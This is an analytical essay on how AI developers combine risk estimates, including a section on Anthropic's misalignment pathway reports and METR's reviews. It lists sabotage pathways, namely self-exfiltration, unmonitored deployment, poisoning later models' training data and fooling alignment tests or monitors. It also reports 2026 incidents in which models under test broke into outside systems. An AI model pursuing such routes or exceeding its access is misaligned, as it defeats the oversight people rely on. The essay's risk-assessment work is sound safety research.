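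The Commission doesn't specify how to reach the overall judgement. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and may express their risk estimates in words. If a developer rates a model's risk as "moderate" in four domains, those ratings can't be combined arithmetically to show whether the overall risk is moderate or high. Numerical estimates, such as a 1–2% chance of a stated amount of damage, would be easier to combine, but the Commission only allows them and doesn't require them.

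Outsiders can't easily see how signatories carry out this duty. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and a detailed justification for each model, so the Office may receive overall judgements that the public doesn't. Google's public framework, published nine months after the code, has a section on "risk acceptance determination", but its tests apply to one kind of threshold at a time.

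Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a developer would not proceed if either an individual risk or the aggregate risk was unacceptable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence of what any signatory does. METR did not specify a method but listed three publications that might help. When it revised the template in November 2025, METR kept the judgement of aggregate risk but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

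### Ways to calculate a total

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the first publication on METR's list and the basis for SaferAI's criteria, gives the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The limit covers every route to that outcome, so a developer couldn't meet it by listing attacks on power, water and transport separately. But it doesn't restrict the number of outcomes, and with ten independent outcomes at 10% each, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 65%.

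The second, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, applies the nuclear industry's main method to AI. METR cites it for its descriptions of severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Adding up risks as a PRA does would usually mean working with wide ranges for AI, as in this invented example:

| Domain | Lowest yearly chance of severe harm | Highest yearly chance |
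|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Cyber attack | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Manipulation | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| AI research and misalignment | 0.01% | 0.7% |

If the true values lie within these ranges, the chance of severe harm in at least one domain is at least 0.1%, the largest of the low figures, and at most 2%, the sum of the high ones. The model passes a 1% limit in each of the four domains, but the developer can't show that it passes a 1% limit on the total. To show that, the developer would have to narrow at least two of the ranges or strengthen the safeguards, and the table shows that it should start with cyber attack and AI research.

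METR's third suggestion comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which proposes multiplying each risk's likelihood by its impact. If all the impacts are in the same unit, such as deaths, the results can be added. But the sum is an average amount of harm, so it is open to Kaplan and Garrick's objection that a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can get the same score.

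### Ten small steps

Developers also assess risk one model release at a time. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack starts at 0.1%, ten releases each raise it by 0.2 percentage points, and a developer accepts any increase below 0.5 points. After the tenth release, the chance is 2.1%. The developer would accept all ten releases if it compared each with the one before, but would reject the third if it compared each with the original 0.1%.

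| Comparison | Releases that exceed 0.5 points |
|---|---|
| The previous release | None |
| The last release to have a full assessment | The third, sixth and ninth |
| A world without these models | The third and every later one |

Google's rule for new versions of a model resembles the second comparison. Google measures changes in capability against the last version that had a full assessment, so a series of small improvements should eventually lead to another full assessment. OpenAI normally requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model below the High threshold unless it has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier version to measure the increase from.

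Some thresholds use the third comparison. Google's misuse levels are based on the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model can't stay below these thresholds just because its predecessor was nearly as dangerous.

However, the comparison can change when a developer decides how strong its safeguards must be. Google may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it first confirms that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, and judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its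 safeguards stronger than the other company's.

These comparisons can be correct for a single release. Once nine of the ten models are available, withholding the tenth prevents only 0.2 percentage points of risk. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody decides whether the total risk of 2.1% is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could gradually weaken standards across the industry.

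Even adding up every developer's estimate might not give the total risk. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1.1%. Attackers need only one model, so the chance is still 1.1% when both are available. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk beyond what the other's already creates. The reported increases sum to zero, but withdrawing both models would lower the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point.

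Risk also accumulates across developers whose models create separate dangers. The experts who led the drafting of the Commission's chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If each of 15 companies accepted a 0.1% yearly chance that its model would cause a catastrophe, the combined yearly chance could be as high as 1.5%. The duty to judge overall risk doesn't solve this, because it covers only the risks from the signatory's own model. The owner of an American nuclear plant can track the cumulative effect of its licence changes, but no AI developer has a similar record for the whole industry.

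### Objections to adding

The domains need different experts and safeguards, which is a good reason to study them separately. A biologist who can tell whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen may know little about software flaws. Google recommends a higher level of security for a model that could fully automate AI research than for one that could help with cyber attacks. The results can still be combined, as they are for nuclear plants, where different specialists study fires and earthquakes and the core damage frequencies are then added.

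It is harder to answer the objection that capability thresholds aren't probabilities. A model that is four-fifths of the way to both a biological threshold and a cyber threshold has not crossed some combined threshold. To get a number that can be added, the developer must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would get past the safeguards, and how often they would then succeed. With 50 serious attempts a year, a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1% chance of success after that, the expected number of attacks is:

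50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year

If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be from about 0.0004 to 0.27 attacks a year. A developer that published only the middle figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is, and might use it to justify a release that the evidence doesn't support. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

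Collman and colleagues reply that developers should publish numbers even when they are guesses, then revise them as they learn more. They think wide uncertainty is the honest result of assessing something that people understand poorly. They want developers to estimate the total risk their work poses to society, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They suspect that developers avoid making this estimate because an honest total would look unacceptable, but they offer no calculation of their own.

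A company that releases a model has already guessed that its total risk is acceptable, whether or not it wrote down a number. The range from 0.0004 to 0.27 is too wide to rank two similar models, but it shows that the company can't yet claim the risk is below 1%. There is therefore a strong case for publishing the whole range and its assumptions, but a weak one for publishing a single figure.

Developers could also argue that the total risk is acceptable even if they haven't calculated it precisely. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments about risk backed by evidence, although OpenAI doubts that they can yet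 be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case could include a section on all the remaining risks combined, and reviewers could challenge that section even if some of its estimates were in words rather than numbers.

### Harms that make each other worse

Adding separately estimated risks can also give too low a total because the harms interact. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" AI risk, in which many smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock it could once have survived becomes catastrophic.

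Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 1,000 people if the public followed medical advice, but 5,000 if it didn't. An assessor who looks only at biology and assumes people follow the advice expects an average of 10 deaths a year. There is also a 20% chance that AI-driven manipulation, which kills nobody directly, has destroyed trust in the advice by the time of an attack. Adding the two estimates gives 10 deaths a year, but the true average is 18.

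A developer could catch this by assessing the two domains together, as nuclear analysts do with pairs of external hazards. OpenAI's criteria make it difficult to set a threshold for the manipulation itself, because a slow loss of trust isn't felt all at once and people might still be able to repair it for a long time.

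## Misalignment pathways in developers' risk reports, 2025 and 2026

A developer can also divide a single domain of AI risk into parts. A misaligned model acts in ways its developer didn't intend and would object to. Anthropic assesses the danger from such a model by listing pathways, specific routes by which it could cause serious harm, and examining them one by one. Nearly all of these pathways begin with the same cause, a model disposed to follow them, whereas fires and earthquakes at a nuclear plant mostly have separate causes.

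### Nine pathways in the pilot report

Anthropic published its first assessment of this kind, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its safety policy.

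The pilot mainly concerned the model Claude Opus 4. For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how many misaligned actions the model would need to take and how difficult they would be. It then labelled each reason for reassurance weak, moderate or strong. Two of those reasons apply to every pathway:

| Pathway | Actions needed | Model unlikely to want this | Monitoring and related safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
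| Doing deliberately poor work across safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Few, simple | Moderate | Weak |
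| Copying itself to outside computers and operating there | Few, complex | Moderate | Strong |
| Running unmonitored on the developer's own computers | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |

The nine pathways Anthropic chose are intermediate events that could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic expected nearly all the risk within its scope to involve these events or similar ones that the same safeguards would address. The first seven concern the model's use inside Anthropic, where models are likely to get powerful access first and where sabotage could most affect later AI development.

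At the start, Anthropic excluded harms in which people's deliberate wrongdoing plays a central part, and lesser forms of misalignment such as flattering users. It also gave low priority to risks from outside customers who connect the model to powerful tools of their own. It said it is less able to measure and manage those risks, but that this was not a major reason for the choice. Unlike a nuclear analyst who drops a fire compartment, Anthropic gave no estimate of the risk it set aside.

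### From nine assessments to one verdict

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It did not calculate this by adding up the risks from each pathway, because it had not assigned the pathways probabilities. Its staff didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise figure, and they could not confidently rank the pathways by expected harm.

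The verdict relied heavily on three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next. Anthropic didn't consider these claims sufficient, so it used the pathway assessments to look for dangers the claims didn't rule out.

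Leaks were the clearest example, because a model could leak secrets in a single careless or misguided act, without much skill or any lasting goal. Anthropic tested Opus 4 ten times in each of 11 invented situations where it came across apparent evidence of serious wrongdoing at an AI company, and the model never leaked anything. But if the 110 runs were independent, a model that leaked 2.7% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of leaking in none of them. Anthropic considered leaks the pathway most likely to cause a significant incident, though also the furthest removed from a catastrophe.

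Anthropic also described several of the threats as having similarly low risk. If no pathway dominates, the total risk could be several times the risk from any one of them. The label "very low" may already allow for this, but readers can't check because Anthropic didn't define it as a range of probabilities.

The pathways also overlap. To avoid counting one event twice, Anthropic classified an unmonitored deployment lasting less than a few days as targeted sabotage of safety research. One pathway can make another easier. For example, a model running without monitoring could more easily tamper with training data, so these two pathways together may be more dangerous than separate assessments suggest.

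### Why adding the pathways can mislead

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is disposed to sabotage its developer, and that without this disposition it would never try. If it has the disposition, each of eight pathways has a 10% chance of succeeding. The risk from one pathway is:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

Adding the eight gives 1.6%. But the model must have the disposition before any of them can succeed. If the pathways succeed or fail independently once it does, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

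0.02 × (1 − 0.9⁸) ≈ 1.1%

With a cutoff of 1%, the developer would pass every pathway, although their total exceeds the cutoff.

The total also depends on what the pathways have in common after the model starts trying:

| If the model has the disposition | Chance that at least one pathway succeeds |
|---|---|
| All eight succeed together or none does | 0.2% |
| They succeed or fail independently | 1.1% |
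| No two can succeed together | 1.6% |

The first row might describe a developer whose only real protection is one monitoring system. If the model can evade that system, every pathway is open. The sum of 1.6% is an upper limit in all three rows, but it can be eight times too high.

The sum becomes even less useful as the number of pathways grows. A hundred pathways like these would add up to 20%, but the true total couldn't exceed 2%, the chance that the model has the disposition. To meet a cap on the sum, the developer would have to study small differences between pathways, when it would learn more by studying their shared cause.

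Because the pathways share a cause, evidence about one also changes the estimates for the others. If the developer caught the model deliberately attempting sabotage, the chance of the disposition would rise from 2% to nearly 100%. The risk from each of the other seven pathways would rise from 0.2% to about 10%, and the chance that at least one of them succeeded would be about 52% unless the developer intervened. An assessor who treated the pathways as unrelated would revise only one estimate.

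### One argument against every pathway

Suppose tests of the model's behaviour reduce the estimated chance of the disposition from 2% to 0.2%. The total for the eight pathways would then fall to about 0.11%, well below the cutoff. The developer doesn't need a separate argument for each pathway, and the result also covers unlisted pathways, because they depend on the same disposition. Dividing the pathways more finely doesn't change the result.

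But if the argument is wrong, so are all the estimates. A model that has the disposition but passed the tests has a 57% chance of succeeding through at least one of the eight pathways. If the eight separate assessments all relied on the same tests, none of them would reveal the error.

Doubt about the tests also limits how much reassurance they can give. If the model can fool them completely, the results provide no evidence about the disposition, and its probability stays at 2%. A 10% chance that the model can do this leaves an overall probability of at least 0.2%, even after a perfect result. To reduce it further, the developer would have to show that the model can't fool the tests.

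In the pilot, Anthropic used the claim that the model was unlikely to want to do harm to support all nine pathway assessments, but called this support strong for only three. Two of those three pathways required many misaligned actions and the third a moderate number, so a model would probably need a lasting goal to complete them. A single leak could come from an unusual prompt that briefly changed the model's behaviour. Evidence that the model has no lasting disposition to do harm is weaker protection against such a leak, which is a good reason to combine the general argument about the model's disposition with a list of pathways.

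### A new division in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 and again found the sabotage risk very low but not negligible. Its wider risk report that month had eight numbered pathways, which no longer included leaks, and a section for others. The change could be justified because leaks are further removed from catastrophe, but Anthropic had been less able to rule them out than any other pathway on its earlier list.

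A change in how people use a model can also create new pathways to harm. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June, it still considered alignment risk low but said that general availability opened "new pathways from which harm could arise".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) kept eight pathways but changed how it calculated their risk. It divided misalignment into forms known and unknown to Anthropic, and divided the unknown forms into those that would appear across many situations and those that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the expected harm if it does and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

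These categories are a better basis for adding up risk than the list of pathways because they don't overlap. Each category contains all the listed pathways that a given kind of misalignment might lead to, so the shared cause is counted only once. However, Anthropic described the factors with words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which can't be multiplied or added.

Several of the factors also depend on one claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. In the invented example, a model with such abilities might pass tests designed to reveal its disposition and later evade monitoring. If that raised the chance of the disposition from 2% to 10%, and each pathway's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the total would rise from 1.1% to almost 10%. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger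 covert capabilities than it believed, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

Google's and OpenAI's safety frameworks don't divide misalignment into pathways, so they give a reviewer no comparable list to add up.

### Is the list enough?

In the pilot, Anthropic claimed only that the evidence for its limited list of risks could also address any other severe sabotage pathway. It said it wasn't arguing that the list was sufficient. In August, it included "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight main claims supporting its verdict.

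The blogger thezvi rejected that claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August assessment. He found the list of eight pathways useful and necessary, but didn't think ruling them out ruled out everything else. Anthropic had already thought about how to prevent those eight, so they were a poor sample of the dangers it hadn't anticipated.

His objection is convincing for safeguards designed around a particular pathway. Limits on how fast data can leave a data centre make it harder for a model to copy itself out, but do little to stop it from misleading a government. The objection is weaker for evidence that a model lacks the skill or inclination for any kind of sabotage, since that evidence doesn't depend on the list of pathways.

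As thezvi describes the definitions, misalignment counts as "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Misalignment that could cause a catastrophe by some other route would not meet that definition, so he wanted a more general one.

Thezvi also found a problem in how Anthropic combined its ratings. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", but it rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, one part of the total, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating had to be at least "low". Anthropic did choose "low", but because of increased uncertainty. Thezvi would have been inclined to choose "medium", and noted that the labels have no strict definitions.

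### What METR concluded

METR, the nonprofit whose template calls for developers to judge aggregate risk, has reviewed several of these assessments. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also accepted the verdict on Opus 4.6 but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR's confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. METR (2026) disagreed most with Anthropic about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, and pointed to misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. That criticism affects every pathway, because Anthropic draws reassurance about each one from the same assessment.

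In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during that process. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

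METR's agreement is useful evidence for the overall verdict, but it doesn't show that the list of pathways is complete. A reviewer can believe that current models are too limited to cause a catastrophe and still doubt that the eight pathways cover every way a model could cause one. As models become more capable, their limits will give less protection against errors in the list.

### Events outside the list

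In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. It described a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026), citing the company's October filing for a share offering, reports that in one case an early model gained administrator access and reached an individual's personal information.

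No pathway in the pilot describes a model breaking into an unrelated organisation during a test. The closest is the one in which a model copies itself to outside computers, but these models reached other people's systems without copying themselves there. The pathway for other AI developers concerns models that those developers use in their own research. Anthropic therefore had no rating for this kind of event to compare with what happened.

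The list can reasonably be defended because Anthropic was looking for routes to catastrophe, and none of the four incidents was a catastrophe. The models may also have believed they were attacking simulated targets. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, covered the unintended side effects of misaligned actions but excluded "honest mistakes". Anthropic said in its October filing that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

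If that is right, the incidents should only slightly raise the estimated chance that a model has a disposition to sabotage. But they show that a model can cause serious trouble without one. Thezvi argues that the events at OpenAI mostly involved incidental harm, including damage to a training process, and that a threat model built around intentional harm is too narrow. In the invented example, the total would need another term for harm that doesn't begin with the disposition, and evidence against the disposition would not reduce that term.

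Anthropic's August report raised the overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic also suspended some tests and higher-risk training environments. The report didn't add a pathway for the incidents. Raising the overall rating is a sensible response to evidence that the analysis may be incomplete, but it doesn't show how much risk Anthropic now assigns to events outside the listed pathways.

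### Inferring the total from four incidents

The number of incidents is hard to turn into a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought internet access had been possible, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the four incidents already known and no others as severe, or one in 120 million. The first rate is more relevant to tests that might have internet access by mistake, and the second mostly reflects how many transcripts could not have produced such an incident.

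One partner's configuration mistake made all four incidents possible, so they weren't independent and may be closer to one failure of oversight than to four. If they had been independent, four in a given period would be consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten. Fixing the mistake could prevent every repeat of this kind of incident while leaving other unlisted kinds as likely as before.

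Anthropic's wider search also screened out most transcripts at its first stage. That stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review, leaving out about 472 million. If it missed an incident in one of every 100 million of those, nearly five incidents would remain undiscovered. The search found all four known incidents again, which suggests it would catch similar ones, but this is weaker evidence that it would catch incidents that look different.

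Anthropic was slow to find these incidents. The fourth dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Nobody knew about it when Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk in February, or when METR was reassured by the model's record in public use. The incident happened during testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that a record may look clean partly because nobody has noticed the problems. In its October filing, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

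The 2026 breaches count as at least one surprise in Kaplan and Garrick's extra category. That is enough to reject a claim that the lists covered every serious way a model could get out of control, but not to estimate the omitted risk of catastrophe, which also depends on how often such an event would become one. If four breaches occurred each year and one in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.004 a year. If one in 100,000 did, it would be 0.00004. Four breaches without a catastrophe are too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth.
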